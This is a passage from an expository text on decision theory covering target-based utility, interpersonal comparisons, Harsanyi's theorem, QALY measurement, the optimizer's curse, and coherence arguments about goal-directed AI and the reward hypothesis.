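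This reading also explains caution differently. Suppose the risk-averse person whose utility for $x$ pounds was $\sqrt{x}$ can win at most £100. Scaling her utility to run from 0 to 1 gives $\sqrt{x}/10$. Her target is then £25 or less with probability 0.5, and more than £81 with probability only 0.1. She prefers safe money because a modest amount will probably be enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe such a person as a believer in Murphy's law, because bad results are the most likely under her benchmark.

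If someone's target is probably close to what she already has, her utility function is S-shaped and rises fastest around her present position. She avoids risks when she stands to gain and takes them when she stands to lose, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found people tend to do.

### When the target depends on events

Multiplying the chance of each outcome by the chance that it meets the target is correct only if the outcome and the target are independent, meaning that getting a particular outcome is not evidence about what the target is. Bordley and LiCalzi show how independence can fail with the example of an investor whose target depends on inflation.

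Suppose she wants her savings to gain about 2% in purchasing power, and that inflation will be either 6% or 1%, with equal probability. She then needs a return of about 8% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low. Compare two portfolios:

| | High inflation | Low inflation | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return she needs | 8% | 3% | |
| First portfolio | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| Second portfolio | 1% | 5% | 0.5 |

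Each portfolio gives an even chance of a 5% or 1% return, so both have the same expected utility under any utility function for returns. Yet only the second can meet her target. A 5% return is good enough when inflation is low but not when it is high, and a utility function that assigns a single number to 5% cannot reflect this.

She can solve the problem by describing the outcomes as returns after inflation. The first portfolio then returns about −1% or 0%, and the second about −5% or 4%. Her target is now 2% whatever inflation does, so it is independent of the results and an ordinary utility function works again. If no such description is available, one can let the utility of an outcome vary with the state. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, prove that, under mild conditions, maximizing the chance of meeting a target is equivalent to maximizing ordinary expected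 utility if the target is independent of the acts, and state-dependent expected utility if it is not.

The target might also depend on which gamble the agent is considering, and her choices can then violate the independence axiom. In the Allais choices, let winning nothing have a utility of 0 and winning 500 million francs a utility of 1. The utility of 100 million is the probability that it meets the target. Suppose this probability is 0.95 when she is choosing between the attractive options 1 and 2, but 0.8 when she is choosing between the poorer options 3 and 4. Option 1 meets the target with probability 0.95 and option 2 with probability $0.1 + 0.89 \times 0.95 = 0.9455$. Option 3 meets it with probability $0.11 \times 0.8 = 0.088$ and option 4 with probability 0.1. She therefore chooses options 1 and 4, as many people do.

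This result requires her target to fall as her prospects improve. Castagnoli and Li Calzi find that natural, and connect it with the advice to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. Bordley and LiCalzi, however, think people in real life often do the opposite, raising their expectations when they have a promising option and lowering them when they have a poor one. They consider a target that moves part of the way towards whatever the agent gets. This doesn't affect her choices, because she meets the new target exactly when she would have met the old one. Marco LiCalzi co-wrote both papers, yet they give opposite accounts of how targets adjust. If people really had such targets in mind, psychologists could find out which account is right.

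### Is there a target?

Bordley and LiCalzi say we can't tell whether someone who obeys Savage's axioms is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. To prove this, they start with the agent's utility function and use a random number between 0 and 1 to set the target. For the traveller, the target is the dinner if the number is at most 0.6 and the ceremony otherwise. The number comes from a separate set of possibilities, unrelated to storms, trains or anything else that affects where she ends up. This construction works for anyone with a bounded utility function, so it is no evidence that the traveller has a target.

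Castagnoli and LiCalzi acknowledged in 2006 that an agent's preferences among the original acts reveal nothing substantial about the hidden possibilities on which the target depends. In their 1996 paper, they had suggested three things the target could represent: what the agent would get by declining all the gambles, a minimum she must reach but knows only roughly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. They admitted that none of these completely convinced them.

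Some people do have uncertain targets, though. Suppose the traveller cares only about not hurting the bride. Coming to the ceremony will certainly satisfy the bride, and the traveller thinks there is a 0.6 chance that coming to the dinner would be enough. A second traveller wants to enjoy the wedding as much as she can, and she likes ceremonies more than dinners by an amount that also gives the dinner a utility of 0.6. The two travellers make the same choices between all the tickets, although only the first has an all-or-nothing aim.

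The two travellers would behave differently if they could telephone the bride. If the bride tells the first traveller that dinner is enough, she takes the train and is certain to meet her target. If the bride says that only the ceremony will do, she flies and meets it with probability 0.7. Before calling, her chance of success is therefore $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$, compared with 0.7 if she flies without asking. The second traveller has no reason to call, because nothing the bride could say would change how much this traveller enjoys dinners. So the two descriptions agree only while the options are limited to gambles over the ceremony, the dinner and absence. When an agent can also find out about the target, whether she really has one affects what she does.

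The first traveller's utility of 0.6 for the dinner was a degree of belief about the bride, and the call changes it to 1 or 0. It changes because "dinner" does not fully describe what the traveller cares about, and news of a leaking tent would lower it in much the same way.

Real targets are easier to find in organizations. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an academic department whose members all want it to be in the top five of a national ranking but disagree about how many publications and good teaching evaluations that will take. If each member scores every possible record of publications and teaching, the scores reflect opinions about the ranking, and the members can settle their differences with evidence. But the members could give the same scores because each wants to advance his own reputation. The scores would then reflect different desires, which evidence about the ranking may not reconcile,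 and the utilities alone wouldn't show which case applied.

### Goals as detailed models

On the target-based reading, an agent still needs a complete ranking of outcomes, and every outcome gets a number. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions this starting point in *On Goal-Models* (2026). He suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world-model, the internal picture an agent uses to predict what will happen, except that a goal represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate and says he does not know exactly what a world-model is either.

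Ngo's main contrast is between utility functions, which are "global but shallow", and goal-models, which are "local but deep". A typical utility function in economics can score any situation, but only from a few simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral instead has a detailed sense of how the parts should fit together. She may be unable to score another cathedral by its distance from her ideal, or to compare a chance of building one cathedral with a different chance of building another. But she can tell which changes to her design would bring it closer to what she wants.

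A rocket locked on to a target works in a similar way. It repeatedly checks whether it is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the left or two miles to the right. It has a target state but needs no ranking of all the other states. A theorist could still assign utilities that fit its movements, as one can for almost any behaviour, but they would not describe how it steers.

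A commenter on Ngo's essay compares the two kinds of description to a computer program and a table of its outputs. Different programs can produce the same table, so the table doesn't show how any of them works. The commenter adds that one can sometimes derive a preference ranking from a goal-model, but the ranking may be only partial or approximate. Another commenter describes decision transformers, programs that learn to predict what players do in recorded games. A user makes one play by asking it to predict the next move in a game that the player goes on to win. The program often plays reasonably well, although it has no utility function. However, it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it predicts the move a winning player would probably make, and that may not be the best one.

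If the architect has no view about the two chances, her preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function represents them. A set of functions might, as it did for the undecided traveller. If she would rather have any chance of her ideal, however small, than be certain of the second-best cathedral, she violates the continuity axiom instead. Ngo's examples are therefore partly a challenge to the axioms. They also concern how an agent who does satisfy the axioms comes to act as she does, which the axioms leave open.

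Ngo concedes that steering is not enough when the goal is far away. A school pupil who wants to run a large company cannot get there by small corrections and must first choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests that people also make these choices by steering, but at a higher level, picking the goals and plans that best fit their picture of themselves, for example as successful or as a good person. That may explain why the traveller wants to be at the wedding. It helps less at the ticket office, where she must compare a 0.7 chance of the ceremony with the certainty of dinner, because even a detailed picture of herself at the wedding does not contain that comparison.

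## Using utility to score results

A utility function can be useful to an observer even if the traveller never consults it. Suppose her sister scores the journey using the traveller's utilities, giving the flight an expected score of 0.7 and the train 0.6. What can the sister conclude from these numbers?

### What survives a change of scale

She might divide 0.7 by 0.6 and conclude that the flight is 17% better. But the traveller's choices leave the zero and the unit of the scale open, so the sister could just as well multiply every utility by 10 and add 100:

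| | $u$ | $10u + 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | 1 | 110 |
| Flight | 0.7 | 107 |
| Train (dinner) | 0.6 | 106 |
| Absence | 0 | 100 |

The flight now scores less than 1% higher than the train, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. The sister could make this percentage almost anything by moving the zero.

Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The gap between the two tickets is a tenth of the gap between missing the wedding and seeing the ceremony (0.1 out of 1, or 1 out of 10). This means the traveller values switching from the train to the flight as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of seeing the ceremony instead of missing the wedding.

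The choice of zero also matters when the sister adds up scores. Suppose the traveller sees one ceremony this year and gets to two dinners next year. The totals are 1 and 1.2, so next year looks better. If the sister first subtracts 1 from every utility, the totals are 0 and −0.8, and this year looks better. To compare totals for different numbers of weddings, she needs a reason to score a particular result as zero, and the traveller's preferences between gambles over a single wedding do not provide one.

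In Jeffrey's theory, even ratios of utility differences can change. In one of the two earlier descriptions of the traveller, reaching the ceremony is twice as far from zero as not reaching it, and in the other it is half as far. An observer who wants to compare utility differences must first decide what probabilities the traveller assigns.

### Comparing people, or one person at two times

The couple can move either the traveller or the bride's uncle from the dinner to the ceremony, but not both. Based on the uncle's choices between gambles, he scores absence at 0, the dinner at 0.9 and the ceremony at 1. The move would raise the traveller's score by 0.4 and his by only 0.1. But his scale could equally run from 0 to 10, and then the move would raise his score by 1.

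To compare the guests' gains, the couple need an exchange rate between the two units, such as a judgment that a particular gain of hers is as large as a particular gain of his. To say which guest ended up better off, they also need a common zero. They can't get either from the guests' choices, since each guest chooses only between gambles over his or her own outcomes.

The same difficulty arises when one person's preferences change. Suppose the traveller's choices put the dinner at 0.6 this year and 0.8 next year. Her sister cannot conclude that the dinner has become better for the traveller. The dinner may matter to the traveller as much as before, while the ceremony has dropped from 1 to 0.75 on the old scale. The dinner would then score 0.8 because 0.6 is 80% of 0.75. Or the ceremony and the dinner may both be unchanged while absence has dropped from 0 to −1. The sister can tell these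 cases apart only if she has reason to think that two outcomes matter as much to the traveller as they did before.

The traveller must also decide which preferences to judge her choice by. If she books the flight when the dinner's utility is 0.6, and her preferences change on the way to the airport, the flight was the better ticket by her old utilities and the train by her new ones. Expected utility theory gives no reason to favour either set of utilities.

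### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show how to combine different people's utilities into an overall ranking of plans, such as the couple's ranking of ways to seat their guests. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that the overall ranking respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone finds one plan at least as good as another, that plan ranks at least as high, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it ranks higher. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must follow a sum of the individuals' utilities.

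Let $U_1, \ldots, U_n$ be the individuals' expected utilities for a plan, and $W$ the expected utility that represents the overall ranking.

1. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the overall ranking. So $W$ depends only on $U_1, \ldots, U_n$.
2. Toss a coin to choose between two plans. Each person's expected utility for the toss is the average of his or her utilities for the two plans, and $W$ for the toss is the average of the two values of $W$. The same holds for any other odds.
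3. A function that respects averages in this way must have the form $W = c + a_1U_1 + \cdots + a_nU_n$.
4. Since $W$ rises when one person gains and nobody loses, each weight $a_i$ is positive. Each person's unit is arbitrary, so the theorist can rescale $U_i$ to absorb its weight, and can drop $c$. What remains is a plain sum.

In step 4, the weights come from the couple's own ranking, so the theorem does not supply the missing exchange rate. If the couple care twice as much about the uncle as about the traveller, the uncle's rescaled utilities will include that double weight.

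The assumptions are strong enough to rule out some preferences for equality. Suppose the couple can use a coin toss in one of two ways. Under the first plan, either both guests see the ceremony or both miss the wedding. Under the second, the coin decides which guest sees the ceremony and which misses the wedding. Each guest has an even chance of seeing the ceremony under either plan, so both are indifferent, and the assumptions require the couple to be indifferent too. Someone who thinks equality matters may prefer the first plan, because it never leaves one guest worse off than the other. Diamond's example of the two patients and one kidney, originally an objection to Harsanyi, challenges a different assumption, that the overall ranking should obey independence.

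Broome shows that requiring unanimity creates another problem when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose the traveller thinks a storm has a probability of 0.3 and her uncle thinks 0.8. The overall ranking must match hers for plans that affect only her, which means using 0.3, and match his for plans that affect only him, which means using 0.8. A ranking that obeys the axioms can't use both, so no overall ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Requiring unanimity only about final outcomes would avoid this conflict, but Broome doubts that it works in principle, because on Jeffrey's view even a preference between outcomes depends on beliefs about what will follow.

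### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that one situation is better than another when it contains more total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these utilities measure welfare. Utility and welfare might rank a person's outcomes in the same order but space them differently.

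Suppose two guests are both like Eve, who gave the dinner a utility of 0.6 because she dislikes risk, although she thought its value was only halfway between no invitation and the ceremony. The couple count the two guests equally, and can either invite both to the dinner only, or invite one to the ceremony and the other to nothing. The utilities add up to 1.2 for the first plan and 1 for the second, so the first is better by Harsanyi's sum. But if the dinner gives a guest half as much welfare as the ceremony, as Eve thinks, total welfare is 1 under both plans, and a utilitarian should be indifferent between them.

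In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" had an exact meaning that he could have got wrong. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the edge length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people before the 1940s could agree which of two lives went better without meaning anything definite by "twice as much better". If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word exact by tying it to choices under risk, although he should have said that he was doing so.

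Greaves knows of only three attempts to fix a welfare scale without using gambles. One counts the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness. Another measures the brain process that happiness depends on, assuming such a process exists and has a natural scale. Both assume that welfare is happiness. The third adds up contributions from separate parts of a life, such as health and education, which works only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others.

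Greaves's reply is persuasive about what earlier utilitarians meant, but it is less helpful to an observer who has heard from Eve that the dinner is halfway. The observer may still define Eve's welfare at the dinner as 0.6, but then her dislike of risk raises her measured welfare at a dinner that involves no risk. Greaves also accepts the separate objection about weights, so even on her view the theorem does not show that everyone's welfare should count equally.

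### Health on a scale from death to full health

Health economists routinely compare and add scores across people. Their original method for scoring a state of health is the standard gamble, which works like the wedding questions. Suppose a patient with severe arthritis could have an operation that either restores full health or kills her. If she is indifferent between having the operation and living with arthritis when the chance of success is 0.8, her current state gets a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

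In a time trade-off, the respondent gives up years of life instead of taking a risk. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a severe skin disease, used the usual form, in which interviewers asked members of the public to choose between ten years in a described state and a shorter time, $t$ years, in full health. They varied $t$ until the respondent was indifferent, and recorded $t/10$ as the utility. A rating scale is simpler, since respondents mark on a line how good a state is. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles and found that time trade-offs were the most common method (40%), followed by rating scales (31%) and standard gambles (29%).

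Economists multiply these utilities by time to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A treatment that raises a patient's utility from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years adds three QALYs. This multiplication requires a true zero, which is set at death, so a year in a state worth 0 adds nothing.

If people valued their lives by this formula, the first two methods would agree. Someone who values a year in a state at $q$ would accept the standard gamble when the chance of success exceeded $q$, and would exchange ten years in the state for $10q$ healthy ones. But *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports that the two methods typically give different values for the same state. Methods that involve no trade-off also give different values. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, cancer patients gave every health state a lower value on a rating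 scale than in a standard gamble. Eve's answers differ in the same direction, and dislike of risk would explain the patients' answers too.

The time trade-off has its own source of error, because people may value later years less than earlier ones. Suppose $T$ years in full health are worth $\sqrt{T}$ to a respondent, and the same time in a certain health state is worth 0.7 times as much. She is indifferent between ten years in that state and $t$ years in full health when $\sqrt{t} = 0.7\sqrt{10}$, so $t$ is 4.9 and the method gives 0.49 instead of 0.7. Reluctance to give up years has the opposite effect, which may be stronger, since Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, mention suspicions that time trade-off values are too high. The number of years in the question can also matter. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015),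 in *The time horizon matters*, asked people about arthritis using either ten years or the time they expected to live, and utilities tended to be lower when the question used expected lifetime.

The 2019 experiment by Lipman, Brouwer and Attema suggests that such distortions explain much of the disagreement. They measured each respondent's loss aversion, treatment of probabilities and attitude to length of life, and corrected the answers for all three. After the corrections, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states. This supports the idea that both sets of answers reflect a common quantity. But the corrections assume that people do not maximize expected utility when they answer, so the corrected values are no longer utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

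A public body has to settle on one set of numbers. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, whose newer version has five levels for each and so describes 3,125 states of health. Since 27 August 2026, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, has used values based on time trade-offs by 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared these with an earlier set based on people in England alone, by applying both to the same 7,169 people's answers:

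| | UK values | England values |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all respondents | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Average for those in very bad health | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| Worst possible state | −0.567 | −0.285 |
| Drop from least to most deprived areas | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| The same drop, in standard deviations | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The two sets of values give similar average scores but differ more on severe states. Replacing a year in the worst state with a year of full health gains 1.567 QALYs under one set and 1.285 under the other, a difference of 22%. Health also looks more unequal between rich and poor areas with the UK values, largely because they spread everyone's scores more widely. This difference between the sets almost disappears when Cheng and colleagues divide by the spread.

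States that respondents consider worse than death get negative values, so death, at 0, is not the bottom of the scale. Using these anchors also requires people to accept some risk of death, or a shorter life, in exchange for better health. In a standard gamble, a patient who refuses any risk of death would give every state a value of 1, even if she badly wanted a cure.

The largest assumption is that the difference in utility between death and full health is the same for everyone. Health economists anchor each person's scale at 0 for death and 1 for full health, whether that person has much to live for or is tired of life. This gives them the exchange rate that the couple lacked, but nobody has measured it. Cheng and colleagues report that critics doubt whether surveys of this kind support the comparisons and sums that QALYs require. A health service could answer that a healthy year should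 count the same whoever lives it. That is a reasonable principle for sharing out treatment, but it is a rule about fairness, and people's choices between gambles provide no evidence for it. The same problem arises when a patient's preferences change during an illness, because using the same anchors before and after assumes that being alive and well is still worth as much to her.

### Good decisions and bad results

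Suppose the traveller flies, a storm grounds the plane, and she misses the wedding. Her cousin, who has the same preferences, takes the train and gets to the dinner. If the sister scores results, the cousin gets 0.6 and the traveller gets 0. If she scores decisions by their expected utility, the traveller gets 0.7 and the cousin gets 0.6, so the traveller chose better but had bad luck.

Results do come to reflect the quality of decisions, but slowly. If storms are independent and the two make ten such journeys, the cousin still has a 15% chance of having the higher average. After a hundred journeys, the chance is about 1%.

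To judge a single decision, the sister needs to know what the traveller could have known. If the traveller could have checked the forecast for free, she was wrong not to, even if the sun shines and she reaches the ceremony. The sister must also decide whose probabilities to use. If she always used the traveller's, she would have to approve of the traveller flying into a hurricane because she felt sure it would turn away.

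### The optimizer's curse

Even when luck averages out, a careful agent's choices can keep turning out worse than she expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. An agent rarely knows an option's exact expected utility, so she estimates it. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected utility she would find with unlimited time and money for the analysis. Her estimates may be unbiased, meaning that each option's errors average out to zero. But she chooses the option with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

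*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through a simple case. Three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

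The proof for the general case takes one line. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. If the agent picks option $k$ and the best option is really $m$, then

$$V_k - \mu_k \ \geq\ V_k - \mu_m \ \geq\ V_m - \mu_m.$$

The first step holds because $m$ has the highest true value, and the second because $k$ has the highest estimate. The last quantity is the error for one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the agent's disappointment averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever she might pick wrongly.

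The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best option 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. An error in the original simulation had made the curse look much milder, with a disappointment of only 0.22 in the first case.

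The agent's choice may still be the best available even though her estimate of what she will get is too optimistic, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). An observer who sees her results fall short of her forecasts year after year therefore can't conclude that she should have chosen differently.

The curse can also lead to a worse choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a donor choosing among 30 charities. The number of lives saved per million dollars had a standard deviation of 100 across the charities. The estimates had a standard error of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half. One of the poorly measured charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best charity. The donor would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring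 the poorly measured charities and choosing the one with the highest estimate among the rest.

### Correcting the estimates

The curse seems to conflict with the earlier result that an agent who conditionalizes cannot expect an option to look better after she gets more evidence. It doesn't, because a raw estimate is only evidence about an option's value. The agent should start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before she sees any estimates, and conditionalize on the estimates. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$, her new expected value for option $i$ is

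$$\hat{\mu}_i = \alpha V_i + (1 - \alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

This pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls unreliable ones furthest. In titotal's simulation, $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the others. With a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 in the first group and 50 in the second. After this correction, the donor chose a well-measured charity 90% of the time, and the choice between the two groups was right about 75% of the time. When three options are all worth 0, a correct prior has no spread, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the agent rightly ignores the estimates.

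*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer (2019)* gives a short proof that this removes the bias. $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ across all situations in which the agent would see exactly the estimates she has seen. This holds even for the option she picks, because the estimates alone determine her pick. So her average disappointment is zero. Her choices are also at least as good on average as before, because she picks the option with the highest expected value given everything she has seen.

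The proof requires her prior to match the way the true values actually arise. Suppose they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the errors also have standard deviation 1, and she chooses among three options. The option she picks is worth 0.60 on average, but what she expects from it depends on her prior:

| Her prior | Weight on the estimate ($\alpha$) | What she expects | Average disappointment |
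|---|---|---|---|
| None (uses raw estimates) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| Mean of 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

If her prior is too wide, most of the curse remains, and if it is too narrow, the option she picks turns out better than she expected, on average. In this example she picks the same option whichever prior she has, because the correction adjusts all three estimates in the same way. If the estimates differed in reliability, a wrong prior could also lead her to pick the wrong option.

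Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested corrections of this kind for Meta, which runs experiments on changes to its products and keeps those that appear to work. In simulations, the correction removed the bias when the prior was correct. When a few changes had much larger effects than the prior allowed for, it shrank the real successes too, and in extreme cases it did worse than the raw estimates. In 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated, a simple correction brought the first results about 12% closer to the repeats on average, and a version that shrinks very large effects less brought them 21% closer.

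Meta can estimate a prior from its many past experiments. A donor comparing charities has much less evidence for estimating one because, as titotal points out, nobody observes the true effects, only estimates that mix real differences with errors. An agent without a trustworthy prior can instead make two independent estimates of each option, choose by the first, and use the second to predict what she will get. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so its errors still average zero for the option she picked. However, she is more likely to pick the wrong option because she chooses with only part of her evidence.

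## Utility over states, over histories and step by step

So far we have assigned utilities to three ways the traveller's journey could end. Suppose she has promised to visit her aunt on the way. She could keep the promise or break it and still reach the ceremony. A utility function over final states gives both journeys the same number if they leave the world in the same state, but a utility function over histories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, can give them different numbers.

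### Aims that leave no trace

The traveller may care about keeping her word even if her aunt has forgotten the promise and nobody will ever know. A detailed enough final state would include the usual traces of a broken promise, such as an offended aunt, but it may not include everything the traveller cares about. Ngo gives two clearer cases in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In the first, an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she succeeded, because people can lose or falsify the records. In the second, a musician wants to play all of a great song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who judge actions by duty or character also care about histories, and that nearly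 everyone judges this way to some extent.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works whether outcomes are states or histories, but the choice affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, her preferences form a cycle and she has wasted \$150. If they are histories, she may just like round trips. Ngo adds that she never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. To say that her preferences are cyclical, a theorist has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

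### Any behaviour maximizes some utility

With histories as outcomes, every agent maximizes some utility function. Take an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history so far, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one the policy allows,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows its policy, even one that only twitches, is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can do better.

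The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used this construction to answer an argument about the danger of advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent that violates expected utility theory is using a worse strategy than it could. A very intelligent agent would correct any such failure that we could find, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous because they would pursue a slightly wrong goal very effectively. Shah replies that the danger comes from pursuing goals, and that an agent can count as maximizing expected utility without pursuing any. People may still choose to build AI systems with goals, but that is a separate argument.

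Shah argues that the theorem has content even if every agent maximizes expected utility, because most of its axioms concern gambles. An observer who knows an agent's policy in a world without chance sees only which history it picks, and ranking that history first is enough to satisfy transitivity. The axioms are harder to satisfy when a theorist fixes the outcomes and asks for preferences between many gambles, including ones the agent will never face. Allais asked questions of this kind, and many people gave answers that together violated the axioms.

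### Simple functions and small targets

The function that fits the twitching creature contains a complete list of its twitches. An observer has to know what the creature will do before writing the function, so the function can't predict anything. The traveller's three utilities are much shorter than a list of her actions, and they predict what she would do if an airline offered her a new ticket. One reply to Shah is therefore to consider only simple utility functions. *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* makes the same point, that expected utility theory seems to predict nothing by itself but becomes weakly predictive when combined with some measure of complexity.

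A useful utility function has to be simple, but it also has to rule out most of what the agent could have done. The simplest function gives every history the same number, and every agent maximizes it. *A simple toy coherence theorem* has to exclude this case. It concerns a world without chance in which only the final state has value, so if all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal.

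Another restriction is that something has a target only if it tends to reach a small set of states from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. The traveller passes if she looks for a bus when the airline cancels her flight. A billiard ball fails because a knock sends it somewhere else. An observer could call every place the ball might stop a target, but then the set would no longer be small. The musician passes only if the observer looks for a small set of histories instead of a small set of final states.

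Both restrictions depend on the observer's judgment, since a function can be short in one language and long in another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes that whether a system meaningfully has goals depends on an arbitrary reference point, for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. These arguments are strongest for borderline cases and weaker for clear ones, since few sensible languages would make a list of a million random twitches shorter than the traveller's three numbers.

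AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but argues that incoherence is still wasteful. If an agent cares where it ends up and keeps spending resources to travel in circles, both the agent and whoever built it have a reason to correct this. That seems right, but it assumes the agent already cares where it ends up, and Shah's point was that intelligence alone does not guarantee this.

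### From histories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to increase the total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. If this is right, a utility function over histories could be written as a sum of rewards, one for each step.

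Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that one method always works. Let $u(h)$ be the utility of the history so far, and let the reward for the next step $t$ be the change it makes:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the starting point. But calculating each reward requires remembering everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when the reward can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on what the agent has just observed and done.

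They prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the agent's preferences over gambles on histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Writing $t \cdot h$ for step $t$ followed by history $h$, the utility function then has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1, is a discount on everything that comes later.

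To see what the fifth axiom requires, suppose the traveller may have to spend a day waiting at an airport before either a good weekend or a dull one. Compare two offers, each decided by a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Wait, then the good weekend | The dull weekend at once |
| Second offer | Wait, then the dull weekend | The good weekend at once |

Both offers give her an even chance of waiting and an even chance of each weekend. They differ only in which weekend she has to wait for. If $\gamma$ is 1, the axiom requires her to be indifferent. If she is impatient she will prefer the second offer, but the axiom then requires that she become indifferent when heads has a certain higher probability, $1/(1+\gamma)$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, so that heads must have a probability of 2/3. If the good weekend is worth 1, the dull one 0 and the wait −0.1, then

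$$\text{first offer: } \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.1 + 0.5 \times 1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 0.267,$$

$$\text{second offer: } \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.1 + 0.5 \times 0) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 0.267.$$

The same $\gamma$ must work for every pair of futures $A$ and $B$ that could follow the wait. In terms of utility, this means

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

Let $B$ be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, the formula in the theorem, with the reward for a step equal to the utility of that step alone. A step can therefore shrink the differences in utility between possible futures, all in the same proportion, but cannot enlarge them or reverse their order.

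The traveller's promise reverses their order. Suppose that she would rather have a free afternoon than visit her aunt, unless she has promised to visit:

| | Visits her aunt | Takes the afternoon off |
|---|---|---|
| Without a promise | 0.5 | 1 |
| After promising | 0.5 | −1 |

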